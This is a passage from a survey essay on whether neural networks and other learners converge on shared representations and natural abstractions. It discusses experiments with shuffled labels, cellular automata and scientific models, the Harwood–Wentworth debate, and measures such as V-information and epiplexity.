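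These results measure *generalization*, or accuracy on unseen inputs, not convergence. High accuracy implies that networks agree in their answers, because two networks that each mislabel 5% of the strings can disagree about at most 10%. But if each mislabels 40%, they might disagree about none of the strings or about 80% of them, so the lower row of the table doesn't show whether the networks converged. The strongly biased networks usually settled on functions simpler than the target. There are few simple functions, so these networks may often have made the same mistakes, and a grid of convergence scores could look different from the grid of errors. Even networks that agreed on every label could use different representations.

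### Real labels and random labels

An older experiment measured the representations directly. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained two groups of five convolutional networks on the same small photographs. One group learned the true labels. The other learned shuffled labels, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". Every network in the second group received the same shuffled labels. All ten networks had the same design and learned their training labels almost perfectly.

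In the early layers, networks trained on true labels were as similar to one another as networks trained on shuffled labels. In the later layers, the networks with true labels were much more alike, though still far from identical. Those with shuffled labels resembled one another no more than they resembled a network with true labels. They also gave different answers for new photographs, while the networks with true labels gave similar ones.

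The five networks with shuffled labels were trained on the same data, but their later layers did not converge. Shared data is therefore not enough, and the labels must also follow from something in the pictures that the networks can detect. This is good evidence that world structure matters, though only for learners with the bias of an ordinary convolutional network, the only kind on which Morcos and colleagues tested the labels. The agreement in the early layers is harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues suggest that these layers contain features such as edge detectors, which any labelling of photographs would require. The photographs and the network design were both the same throughout, so either could explain the agreement.

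In a separate test, they kept the true labels and varied the learner. Wide networks were more alike than narrow ones, and the groups that were more alike also had higher test accuracy (a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and the distance between representations). They also trained 200 networks of the same design at various learning rates, and the networks fell into five distinct clusters. So a training setting can affect which solution a network reaches even when the data and the design stay the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that measures of the kind used here cannot give meaningful results when a representation has more dimensions than there are data points, so similarity scores need calibration before they are compared across studies.

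### Invented physics

Shuffling the labels destroys all their structure at once. To find out which kinds of structure matter, researchers have used *cellular automata*, grids of cells that are each on or off and all update by the same rule, based on the states of nearby cells. Each rule defines the physics of a simple artificial world. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2018) showed that a convolutional network can represent any such automaton. Wide networks also trained almost identically across repetitions, and the complexity of the rule affected the representations that the networks formed.

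Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Relating Generalization in Deep Neural Networks to Sensitivity of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, kept the network mostly fixed and varied the rule. They built the network to be able to represent every rule in the test, so a failure to learn one could not be due to a lack of capacity. The network had to predict the grid a few steps ahead. For each rule they calculated its *perturbation sensitivity*, the probability that a cell's predicted state changes if one randomly chosen cell in its neighbourhood flips. This is 0 for a rule that always gives the same output, about 0.5 for a random function, and 1 for a rule that only records whether an odd number of cells are on. In batches of 2,880 rules, the more sensitive ones took longer to learn, and the difficulty rose steeply above a sensitivity of about 0.3.

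All these rules were local, and the same at every place and time. Locality and symmetry are two of the features Lin and colleagues used to explain why networks handle physical data so well, but evidently they are not sufficient. *Probing the Inductive Bias of Neural Networks through Learning Random Cellular Automata*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches the same conclusion by switching such features on and off in artificial physics. Familiar physical principles helped typical networks to learn, and some were essential, but they did not fully explain which patterns the networks could learn. Success also depended on how many parts of a pattern the network had to consider together, and a measure of this predicted success surprisingly well. This fits the remaining feature on Lin and colleagues' list, low polynomial degree, which limits how many variables can interact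 in a single term.

How hard a rule is to learn also depends on the learner. In the best-known automaton, John Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A very small network can represent this rule with weights set by hand, but earlier researchers found that only much larger networks learned it reliably. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that minimal networks do learn it reliably with a different *activation function*, the formula that turns an artificial neuron's total input into its output. Changing only the learner therefore made the same rule easier to learn. *Exploring Model Depth and Data Complexity Through the Lens of Cellular Automata* describes a small crossed experiment that varied both the rule and the number of layers. Complex rules required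 deeper networks, and with the total number of weights fixed, deep networks did better than shallow ones. A scale of learnability such as perturbation sensitivity therefore describes how a family of rules suits a family of networks, and the order of the rules might be different for another family of networks.

### Familiar and unfamiliar matter

Researchers who compare finished models can vary the inputs even when they can't vary the training. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the representations that 59 models produce when given the same structures. Most of the models were trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters, and others receive the position of every atom.

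Most of the atom-based models had seen similar inorganic materials in training. On these materials, the models that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the best model, while weak models differed from one another. The training data had more influence than the architecture. An eSEN model and an EqV2 model trained on the same collection of materials were more alike than two eSEN models trained on different collections.

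The pattern reversed when the researchers gave the same models larger and more varied molecules, which lay far outside most of their training data. The models clustered by architecture. Nearly all of them predicted poorly, and their representations collapsed into a similar form that lacked much of the information needed to tell the molecules apart. The models' representations of these molecules were more alike in overall geometry than their representations of the familiar materials.

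Training data therefore usually explains why one pair of models is more alike than another on familiar inputs, while architecture usually explains it on unfamiliar ones. This is an interaction, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the experiment with shuffled labels, because nobody assigned the architectures to the data sets at random, and groups that prefer a certain design may also prefer certain data or training methods. The collapse is still a warning, because someone who saw only the high similarity on unfamiliar molecules might conclude that the models had found the real structure of matter, when they had missed the same things.

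High accuracy doesn't guarantee similar representations either. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works for small molecules but not much beyond them. Consistent with this, another model outperformed it on a broader chemical test.

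Language models also have more similar representations of problems that most of them fail to solve. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models and scored the similarity of their representations on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.897 for problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 for those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas common-sense questions can be solved in many ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and note that it needs a separate test. Similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model's eventual success or failure became detectable, and 0.274 in the layers after that. As in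 the networks with shuffled labels, the models were more similar in how they encoded the input than in how they used it.

### Changing the learner's bias

Varying the learner's bias requires building learners that lack the usual bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) shows that this is possible. It examines networks with random weights and finds that simplicity bias depends on particular components and is not inherent in neural networks. One such component is ReLU, a common activation function that passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With other components, a network can be biased towards functions of any level of complexity.

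In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search to learn the activation function, and thus the bias, that made a network perform well on a given task. On several tasks, the learned functions beat ReLU by biasing the network toward more complex solutions. On image classification, the best functions were nearly identical to ReLU and a smoother relative, GeLU.

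The image results bear on whether a bias that the world caused should be attributed to the world. A search that could have moved away from ReLU returned to almost the same function. This suggests that ReLU's bias suits photographs regardless of who or what chooses it, and that its success wasn't just an accident of hardware or fashion, even though engineers adopted it partly for convenience. The evidence is limited because people had chosen the rest of the network and the image collections. The other tasks also show that no single bias suits every purpose. Two learners that adapted to different tasks in the same world could end up with different preferences, and they would then have less reason to converge on anything new.

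The Orb V3 models studied by Edamadaka and colleagues offer a related case. When a structure rotates, the forces between its atoms rotate with it. Some architectures guarantee this symmetry by construction. The Orb V3 models do not, but one version was trained with a penalty for violating it, and its representations closely resembled those of the architectures with the guarantee. The representations of a version trained without the penalty resembled them only weakly, though the two versions also compute forces differently, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation. Engineers can thus supply the same bias through architecture or training and get similar representations. The symmetry is a fact about physics, and all of these models had the same physics in their data, so the versions differed in how strongly they tended to respect it.

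### Before any training

Researchers can also remove learning altogether by comparing networks with random weights. These networks have an architecture but haven't been trained on data from any world, so any similarity between them can't be due to learning. Usama and Chang compared their 14 language models with untrained versions of the same models. The average similarity score was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. A measure based on near neighbours was also lower after training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

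Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and diverge during training, and that the remaining similarity is a residue of shared architecture and shared statistics of language. The untrained baseline does show that a high score is not, by itself, evidence of a common model of reality. But the scores are not enough to establish their explanation of the remaining similarity. All the models read the same problems, and an untrained network probably preserves crude resemblances between texts, such as shared words. Training could replace this crude agreement with agreement about meaning, so the score might fall even as the models came to share more of what matters. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would not solve this problem, because it assumes that the effects of architecture and learning are additive. The baseline also casts less doubt on findings of alignment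 between images and text, because a photograph and its caption have no words or pixels in common for untrained networks to preserve.

Vision researchers often compare artificial networks with another learner, the brain. In 2025, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner reported that untrained convolutional networks can predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people quite well if they have very many channels and pool information over neighbouring parts of the image. Enlarging other architectures in similar ways helped little, so architecture made a large difference without training. It made much less difference in a 2024 comparison by Conwell and colleagues of 224 networks, most of them trained, with human visual cortex. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers (the design behind most language models) did about equally well, and the choice of training images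 had the largest and most consistent effect.

The two results are compatible. A convolutional network has some of the structure of images built in, and a transformer can learn it from enough images, so the difference between them shrinks with training. Conwell's result explains why some trained networks match the brain better than others. It doesn't show that architecture doesn't matter to whether a network matches the brain at all, because the networks compared were all designs that people had kept because they worked well on images.

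Similar scores can also mean that every network falls short in the same way. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans. Some networks fully captured the lower levels of visual processing for real objects, but none fully captured the higher levels, or any level for artificial objects. The results were similar whatever the architecture or training.

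### When easy features dominate

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) searched hundreds of thousands of representational dimensions for ones shared by networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the ones that best matched the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly lowered its similarity to the brain. Chen and Bonner conclude that most of the similarity between artificial and biological vision comes from a core set of representations that diverse systems all learn.

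This looks like strong evidence that world structure explains the convergence, but a bias that the networks share could produce the same result. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that had to report two features of its input. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to find the easy feature, while the hard one depended on the inputs in a highly nonlinear way. The network learned both perfectly, even for new inputs. Yet in its last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the neurons' activity, and the hard one explained only about 5%.

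Comparing representations can then be very misleading. A network that had learned both features looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one with only the hard feature. Networks that had all learned the same hard tasks could even look less like one another than like networks that had learned only easy tasks. Two learners may thus look similar because they share the easy features, or look different even though they compute the same thing.

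One cause of the gap is that networks usually learn easy features earlier. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first. Another cause is that a hard feature can allow several different representations. For example, the function XOR is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs *a* and *b* is 1. A network could compute it with one neuron for "*a* or *b*" and another for "*a* and *b*", which makes its representations of the inputs 01 and 10 identical. Another network could use a neuron for "*a* but not *b*" and another for "*b* but not *a*", which makes 00 and 11 identical instead. Both networks compute XOR correctly, but each discards information that the other keeps, so no transformation can fully convert one representation into the other. By contrast, the natural ways to represent a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear map.

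This helps explain why simple structure in the world favours convergence. A simple target suits a learner with a simplicity bias, and it may also leave fewer ways to represent the answer. Shuffled labels follow no simple rule, and each network can memorise them differently. But "simple" here means easy for a network whose neurons compute weighted sums, and a learner made of other components might find different features easy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that different architectures may have similar brain scores because the simplest or most common features, which any training objective would teach, dominate all of their representations. They also report similar biases in other architectures and under various training methods. The later version, *Representation Biases*, adds that linear features tend to dominate the representations of large language models. The universal dimensions in vision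 might have the same origin. If so, networks and brains do share them, but the dimensions could be a small part of what each system computes.

### What a full crossed experiment would need

Every learner that researchers altered in these experiments was an artificial neural network, and nearly all of them learned by some form of gradient descent. Brains are the only learners in these studies that nobody designed, but they evolved in the same world that the photographs show. The photographs, texts and molecules in the data sets differ in content but come from one world with one physics. Automata and Boolean functions don't depend on that physics, but researchers have mostly used them to measure whether networks learn, not whether they converge. Researchers therefore have almost no convergence scores for very unusual learners in our world, or for any learners in a very different one.

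A better experiment would train every kind of learner in every kind of world. The worlds could be four automata: one with a local rule in which few cells interact at a time, the same automaton with its cells shuffled into a fixed new order, one in which many cells interact jointly, and one updated by coin tosses. The five learners could be an ordinary convolutional network, a chaotic one, one whose components are biased toward complex functions, one whose connections follow the shuffled order of the cells, and a program search without neurons or gradients. Ten runs of each learner in each world would make 200 runs. Each world would have 45 pairs of runs for each kind of learner, and 1,000 pairs that combine two kinds.

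The mixed pairs, which compare two different kinds of learner, matter most. If convergence comes mainly from the world, a convolutional network and a program search should produce summaries of the simple automaton that are almost as similar as those of two convolutional networks. If it comes mainly from shared bias, agreement should be high within each kind of learner and low between kinds. Few pairs in existing studies differ this much. Because the experimenter would assign learners to worlds, the design would also break the link that selection creates between a world and the biases of the learners in it.

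An ordinary convolutional network on the automaton's ordinary grid performs exactly the same computation as a network with shuffled connections on the shuffled grid, since only the names of the cells differ. Their results must therefore match, apart from chance. If the mismatched combinations do worse, the two worlds will still have the same average result over these learners, and the two learners will have the same average over these worlds, so all the systematic variation will lie in the interaction between world and learner. An experimenter who used only ordinary networks would then think the shuffled world lacked structure, although it has just as much as the ordinary one.

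For each combination, the experimenter should report accuracy and similarity separately, along with the similarity of untrained versions where these exist. The experimenter should also include unfamiliar starting grids, on which models may collapse into the same poor representation, and test hard features separately so that results on easy ones don't hide results on hard ones. Because a program has no layer of neurons to compare with a network's, the experimenter should also check whether their predictions agree.

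The list of learners would still depend on what people think to build. An automatic search could reduce this problem by generating designs at random, keeping those that predict well in one world, and testing them in the others. This would extend the search of Teney and colleagues from activation functions to whole learners. It would also directly test the argument from selection by showing whether worlds with different rules favour learners with the same bias.

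## Is an abstraction natural only relative to a learner's senses, goals and limits?

Researchers have hardly tested very unusual learners, so disputes about them still rely on imagined cases. Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, asks which failures to converge would count as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. He describes pairs of learners that lack a common abstraction, and expects defenders of the hypothesis to blame each case on a difference between the two learners or their surroundings. Each explanation adds a condition to the hypothesis. Harwood ends up with four: the learners must have similar senses, similar environments, similar selection pressures and physical limits, and similar goals.

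His examples about senses and environment are easy to accept. If one learner sees the world through a colour camera and another through a black-and-white one, only the first will form an abstraction for blue, but this doesn't suggest that the world lacks structure. A man on North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid outsiders, has no concept of a laptop. That would be surprising only if he still lacked the concept after moving to a city and working on a laptop ten hours a day.

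### The pixel game

Harwood invents a game to illustrate limits and goals. It is played on a 6-by-6 board of black and white squares. The player sees the whole board and can move a cursor one square at a time or flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, the player scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Then a new random board appears.

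A program can play perfectly by listing what to do at every square, which takes 72 instructions, one for each square in each colour. A program that sorts the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" needs only four instructions, plus a definition of the halves. Training will probably produce the shorter program if it penalizes length, and may well produce the list if it doesn't. Two learners with the same senses, world and goal can therefore differ in whether they have the concept "top half".

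Harwood then keeps the pressure for short programs but changes the goal. Player A scores as before. Player B gets a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the inner 4 by 4. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "outer rim" and "inner square".

These two pairs of concepts are unrelated. Eight of the 16 inner squares lie in each half, so learning that a square is in the top half doesn't change the odds that it is an inner one. If A arranges the board perfectly, B scores 18 points out of 36, the same as B would expect from a random board.

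But the game is a weak test of the hypothesis, because its world has almost no structure. The colours start out random and no square affects any other, whereas Wentworth's claim is about systems whose parts interact. The only interesting structure is in the scoring rules, so the players' concepts follow those rules, as expected. One commenter on the post put both players on the same board. Each then has to predict what the other will do, so a capable enough A would also learn "outer rim" and "inner square", because B's goal has become part of A's environment.

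Harwood's example of honeybees is harder to answer. Bees have an abstraction for the dance that tells them where to find nectar, and people do not naturally form it. A defender could reply that people can learn it, and have. Harwood objects that people learned it only because some set out to understand bees, and that even they needed years of study. He thinks it is misleading to say that learners "naturally converge" if they share abstractions only when one works to acquire the other's.

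### Is a hypothesis with four conditions trivial?

Harwood worries that adding all four conditions brings the hypothesis close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which learners that are identical in every respect will share abstractions. He also suspects that, for any abstraction someone names, he could design a learner that lacks it by changing the learner's senses, goals or limits.

He probably could, but one exception would not refute the hypothesis, which is only that a wide variety of learners will share certain abstractions. The four conditions also don't guarantee convergence. The networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on shuffled labels had the same inputs, data, design and objective, and their later layers still failed to converge. The hypothesis that learners converge under Harwood's conditions is therefore not trivial, because it could be false. The conditions do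 make it less useful, because a claim about learners with senses and goals like ours doesn't help anyone worried about other kinds of learners.

Alex Altair, whose conversation with Harwood prompted the post, suggested measuring how different the learners are. Small changes to a learner's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in abstractions might require enormously different goals. Harwood found this promising but knew of no work that had tried it. His own game complicates the idea because the scoring rules for A and B are both very short but their concepts are unrelated, so a suitable measure would have to count the two rules as far apart.

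### Wentworth's replies

In the comments on Harwood's post, Wentworth accepted the condition about environments and rejected the others. He wrote that learners with different senses can converge, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. He called a lack of convergence between learners that differ in their pressures, limits and goals "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. He added the condition that a learner's circumstances must reward fairly general capabilities and the learner must acquire them. A narrower or weaker learner will typically use only some of the natural abstractions, and two such learners will share more of them if they have similar senses or goals.

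This makes the hypothesis bolder than the version Harwood criticized. But we can test it only if we can judge how capable a learner is without looking at its abstractions. Otherwise, defenders could dismiss any learner that fails to converge as insufficiently general.

Wentworth expects capable learners to converge because he holds that reasoning which is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions. A learner can do without them by working at a lower level, for example by simulating every particle, but this may take exponentially more computation or data. It can also use a summary that doesn't match the world, which takes little computation but leads to wrong predictions. He also holds that natural abstractions form a discrete set in any given environment, so learners pick from separate items and not from a continuum. Another commenter illustrates this with length. Different cultures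 have measured it in cubits, yards and metres, so no particular unit is natural, but they all had the concept of distance.

Wentworth points out that people can't see infrared or radio waves but found both useful once they became capable enough. A commenter added that some deafblind people follow speech by touch. These cases show that different senses need not prevent convergence, though they all involve human brains. Wentworth had given an argument about goals earlier that year, in a conversation about a box of gas. It is also well established that simulating large systems in full detail takes a lot of computation. However, nothing in the comments shows that only one set of summaries is both correct and easy to compute, and convergence depends on this. Wentworth asserts without argument that the set is discrete. That claim is testable, since it would be false if learners with slightly different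 goals drew their boundaries in slightly different places, with no preferred positions.

### A box of gas

*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) records a conversation between Soto and Wentworth. Soto suggests that pressure is a useful abstraction for us because we care about large-scale patterns, and that it would be no use to a learner that cared about the exact position of one particular molecule. Wentworth replies that pressure, volume and temperature would still be the natural summary for that learner if it wanted to predict the molecule's position some time ahead.

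His reason is that the molecules' motion is chaotic. In air, a small error in a molecule's direction grows by a factor of a hundred or more at each collision, and ten collisions take about 1.5 nanoseconds. To predict the molecule's path over that time, the learner would need measurements with at least twenty more decimal places than it wants in the answer. Without them, it loses track of the molecule's direction, and its best forecast for a much later time is that the molecule could be almost anywhere in the box.

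Soto objects that pressure doesn't help to locate the molecule either. Wentworth answers that a learner can't simply choose what to track, because its observations determine what it can distinguish. Since those observations have limited precision, the only information in them that still matters later is the pressure, volume and temperature. The learner can discard some of that too, but it can't replace it with something better. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* extends the argument to a superintelligence, which would also have to track conserved quantities such as energy and treat everything else as random. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* states the general principle that only information carried perfectly by deterministic constraints survives over long distances or times.

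This argument is strong for gases. It applies to learners with any goal, as long as their measurements are imprecise and they predict far enough ahead. But over a picosecond, a molecule usually travels in a straight line, so its position and velocity predict its path far better than the pressure does. Wentworth also accepts that chaos in physical systems doesn't explain all human abstractions.

Soto concludes more generally that a learner's senses determine which distinctions it can make, and that a natural abstraction is a summary of those distinctions. An observer with different senses might therefore have different natural abstractions, and these may also depend on the observer's goals if the summary only has to serve a particular purpose. Wentworth replies, "Yup, that all sounds right," conceding that natural abstractions, as he defines them, depend on the observer.

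Soto asks Wentworth why he isn't worried that an AI system might develop a goal about "molecular squiggles" and reshape its abstractions to suit. Wentworth answers that some goals reward general intelligence. He compares them to a board game whose players learn only late on what counts as winning. Until then, a good player gathers resources and information and builds general-purpose tools, and so keeps many abstractions at hand and can pick up new ones quickly. He claims that people are general in this sense, and that the AI systems that matter most will be too. Soto illustrates the idea with a thermal camera, which lets people track infrared light almost as if they could see it. Two learners that keep extending their senses like this should end up tracking similar quantities, whatever senses they started with. Soto points out that this assumes that some simple structure, such as the laws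 of physics, connects what a learner can observe directly with what it can't. He finds the expectation reasonable but would like more quantitative arguments for it.

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* provides the mathematical support for the board-game argument. A regulator is anything that tries to control a system, as a thermostat controls a room. Wentworth gives a fairly general condition under which the best regulator of minimal size has to build a model of the system, because it must store information before it can determine what the information will be for. This is real progress, because the simpler theorems of this family don't constrain a regulator's internal structure, as *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes. But actual learners are neither optimal nor minimal, and a theorem that they need a model would not show that two of them divide the world up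 in the same way.

### Information that a learner can use

Both sides of this debate rely on loose phrases such as "capable enough" and "similar limits". Computer scientists have a more exact way to describe what a particular learner can get from its observations. Claude Shannon's standard measure of information gives the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, but it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this observer with a set *V* of predictors that a given learner is able to use. The uncertainty that remains after seeing *X* is the lowest average error that any of them can reach:

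H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor *f* gives to the correct answer *y* after seeing *x*. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the predictors may only approach.) The *V-information* is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing, which the symbol ∅ stands for:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If *V* contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's measure.

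Harwood's board provides a small example. Let *X* be the row and column of a square chosen at random from the 36. Suppose a learner's predictors can only take a weighted sum of the numbers they receive and turn it into a probability. The table gives the V-information, in bits, about each player's concepts.

| Numbers the predictors receive | Top or bottom half? | Rim or inner square? |
|---|---|---|
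| Row and column | 1.00 | 0 |
| Squared distance from the centre | 0 | 0.99 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Given the row and column, such a learner can separate the halves perfectly, but it can't tell the rim from the inside, because rim squares lie on every side of the inner ones. It can do so if it is also given the squared distance from the centre, which is at most 4.5 for inner squares and at least 6.5 for rim squares. The distance helps this learner even though it adds no information by Shannon's measure, since it can be calculated from the row and column.

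Computation can thus create usable information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the original text, but a reader can use almost none of it until it is decrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation inside a neural network can likewise contain an answer in such a tangled form that a simple predictor gets little from it.

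V-information can represent each of Harwood's conditions. *X* is what the learner senses, *Y* is what its goals make worth predicting, *V* reflects its limits, and the environment determines how often each *x* occurs with each *y*. As he argues, changing any of these can change the result, but V-information also measures by how much. However, it doesn't show whether a learner would find the best predictor in *V*. For example, very small networks can represent the rule of the Game of Life but often fail to learn it.

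### Concepts that only limited learners need

V-information measures how well a learner can predict something, but not how much it has to know to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure this for an observer with limited computing time. Let *T* be the time limit, and consider every program *P* that runs within it and assigns probabilities to the possible data *X*. The best program, P*, minimizes the total

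|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data using that program. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the amount of structure this observer can extract. The second term for P* is the amount of information that still looks random to the observer.

The split between structure and randomness depends on the observer. Suppose a secure random number generator stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million bits of output. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, since the key determines all of it. But if such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, an observer with realistic computing time and no key sees nearly a million random bits and almost no structure.

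Finzi and colleagues found similar differences in one-row cellular automata, where a rule sets each cell's next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Each rule takes only eight bits to write down. When they trained language models to predict the row 48 steps ahead, the models learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked random to them. They kept improving on rule 54, which had the highest epiplexity of the three.

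A limited observer may even need concepts that an unlimited one can skip. In the Game of Life, some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. An observer with enough computing time can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly, without ever noticing a glider. An observer with less time has to learn the different kinds of moving objects, their speeds and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues tested this on rule 54, another cellular automaton, by comparing a model that predicted the final state directly with one that worked through the intermediate steps. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and it learned more structure as computing power increased. Above a certain level, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the amount of structure learned, called epiplexity, dropped sharply, probably because this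 model had learned the short rule.

This complicates Wentworth's appeal to limited computation, since whether a model takes too much computation depends on how much the learner has. Both kinds of model can be efficient and accurate, but only one of them needs anything like a glider. As learners become more capable, they might therefore move away from shared summaries as well as towards them. Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, and expect that with natural data more computation will usually reveal more structure. Nobody can simulate a dog atom by atom, so learners of any realistic size will need something like the concept of a dog to predict what a dog will do.

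The way data are presented also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of the same chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Models given the final position first had more difficulty predicting the data, but they extracted more structure and later judged more accurately who was ahead. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, so two learners with the same score could have learned different things. It also relies on a fixed universal computer to measure program length, so it has the same dependence on language that Müller could not remove.

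### The scale of observation

Harwood's list leaves out the physical scale at which a learner interacts with the world. A learner has to exchange energy with anything it observes, as a camera does when it absorbs light. Cameras mostly record light that people can see, microphones record sounds that people can hear, and people decide where to point them. Networks trained on these recordings may be converging on the statistics of the human-scale world. A network trained only on protein folding or simulated galaxies might settle on very different abstractions. Koepke and colleagues draw a related contrast between one Platonic ideal and many *Umwelten*, a biologist's term for the worlds that different species perceive.

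Combining data from every scale might not produce a single set of abstractions either, because physicists use different theories at different scales, and these do not always join up smoothly. For example, sunlight makes a pattern of bright lines on the bottom of a swimming pool. The theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness along those lines. The wave theory predicts finite brightness with fine fringes, but physicists use ideas from both theories to explain why the fringes lie where they do.

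The point about cameras and microphones is a good reason not to treat agreement between today's networks as evidence about every scale. But the existence of different theories for different scales doesn't show that learners would disagree at any one scale. Physicists have human eyes, yet they learned to use rays, waves and the patterns in between. A better test would be whether two very different learners studying the same scale find the same concepts.

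A similar objection concerns entropy. Physicists calculate the entropy of a classical gas by dividing its possible states into cells and counting the cells. Nothing in classical physics fixes the size of the cells, so the choice seems to be left to each observer. But for a fixed quantity of gas and small enough cells, changing the size only adds a constant to the entropy. Differences in entropy, which are what experiments measure, stay the same.

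### Convergence on human practice

*Reality and Practice*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that networks are converging and accepts the mathematics behind Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis, but argues that the appeal to Plato is unnecessary. The mathematics covers only relations between inputs, and the endpoint it describes is a table of how often things occur together. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, the paper treats categories as useful compressions whose members resemble one another without sharing a single essence. It argues that images and text align because the same human practices, under the same physical constraints, produce both, and that the shared geometry will change as those practices change.

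Human habits affect the entries in the table. Suppose that 2% of photographs show a dog, 1% show a leash and 0.8% show both. If dogs and leashes appeared independently, only 0.02% of photographs would show both. They appear together 40 times as often as that, so their entry in the table is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. If people let their dogs run free and photographed leashes only in shops, the entry might fall to zero without any change in the dogs, while the entry for dogs and fur would hardly change. The table thus combines facts about animals with facts about human habits, and a learner from outside human society would have reason to reproduce only some of it.

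*Reality and Practice* is therefore right that the mathematics doesn't require a single underlying reality with its own preferred description. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a detector responds to horses and to cows on dark nights, correlations alone can't show whether it represents "horse" and sometimes makes mistakes, or represents "horse or cow on a dark night" and makes none. Measures of alignment are built on correlations, so they can't show this either.

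Wentworth had already answered an earlier criticism based on Wittgenstein, *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which GPT-4 wrote with a human's guidance. He replied that his hypothesis is about concepts, not words, and that one word can stand for different natural abstractions in different contexts. This is a fair answer to an argument about language, but it is less effective against *Reality and Practice*, because human habits affect what appears in photographs as well as what words mean.

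### What a learner uses and what it could learn

Many of these disagreements become easier to settle if we separate the abstractions a learner uses from those it could learn with acceptable effort. Differences only in use are harmless, because either learner can take up the other's abstraction when it has a reason to. Player A doesn't use "inner square", but it could get the concept through a short calculation from the row and column. The learner with the black-and-white camera could put a blue filter over the lens and compare the brightness. People did learn the bee dance, though it took years of work.

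This relativity is harmful when a learner could not acquire an abstraction even if it needed to, or when doing so would be prohibitively difficult. Harwood gives the comic example of a tarantula, which could never properly grasp the concept of Bulgaria however many history lectures it attended. Encryption is a more worrying example because the learner that fails may be highly intelligent. If two learners watch the same stream of encrypted symbols, the one without the key will find only noise where the other finds messages, and better general reasoning may never enable it to read them.

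V-information helps to distinguish abstractions a learner could track from those beyond its reach. Here *Y* is the abstraction, *X* is everything the learner could observe with instruments it has the resources to use, and *V* is the set of predictors it could run. If the V-information is close to zero, the abstraction is out of reach. If it is high, the learner could track the abstraction, but the right predictor may still be hard to find. For example, a short decryption program with the correct key written into it may well belong to *V*, but the learner could still fail to find it however long it searched.

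Most of Harwood's examples show only harmless relativity. They refute the claim that learners share abstractions by default, but not the claim that general learners could acquire one another's. Wentworth defends the second claim with an argument about general intelligence. The history of science gives it some support, since people have learned many concepts that their senses and original goals did not supply. But those people were studying nature, not trying to work out another mind's private concepts.

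The box of gas makes that second task look easier than it is, because it has one good summary and no intermediate concepts. Most abstractions depend on others. Someone without concepts of debt and ownership would have to learn both before they could understand a mortgage. If another learner's concepts rest on hundreds of unfamiliar ones, and we don't know what goals they serve, we might be able to learn any one of them but still find that reconstructing the whole system takes too much work. Nobody has measured how quickly the amount of work grows as learners become less alike.

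## What can be guaranteed whatever the learner's bias?

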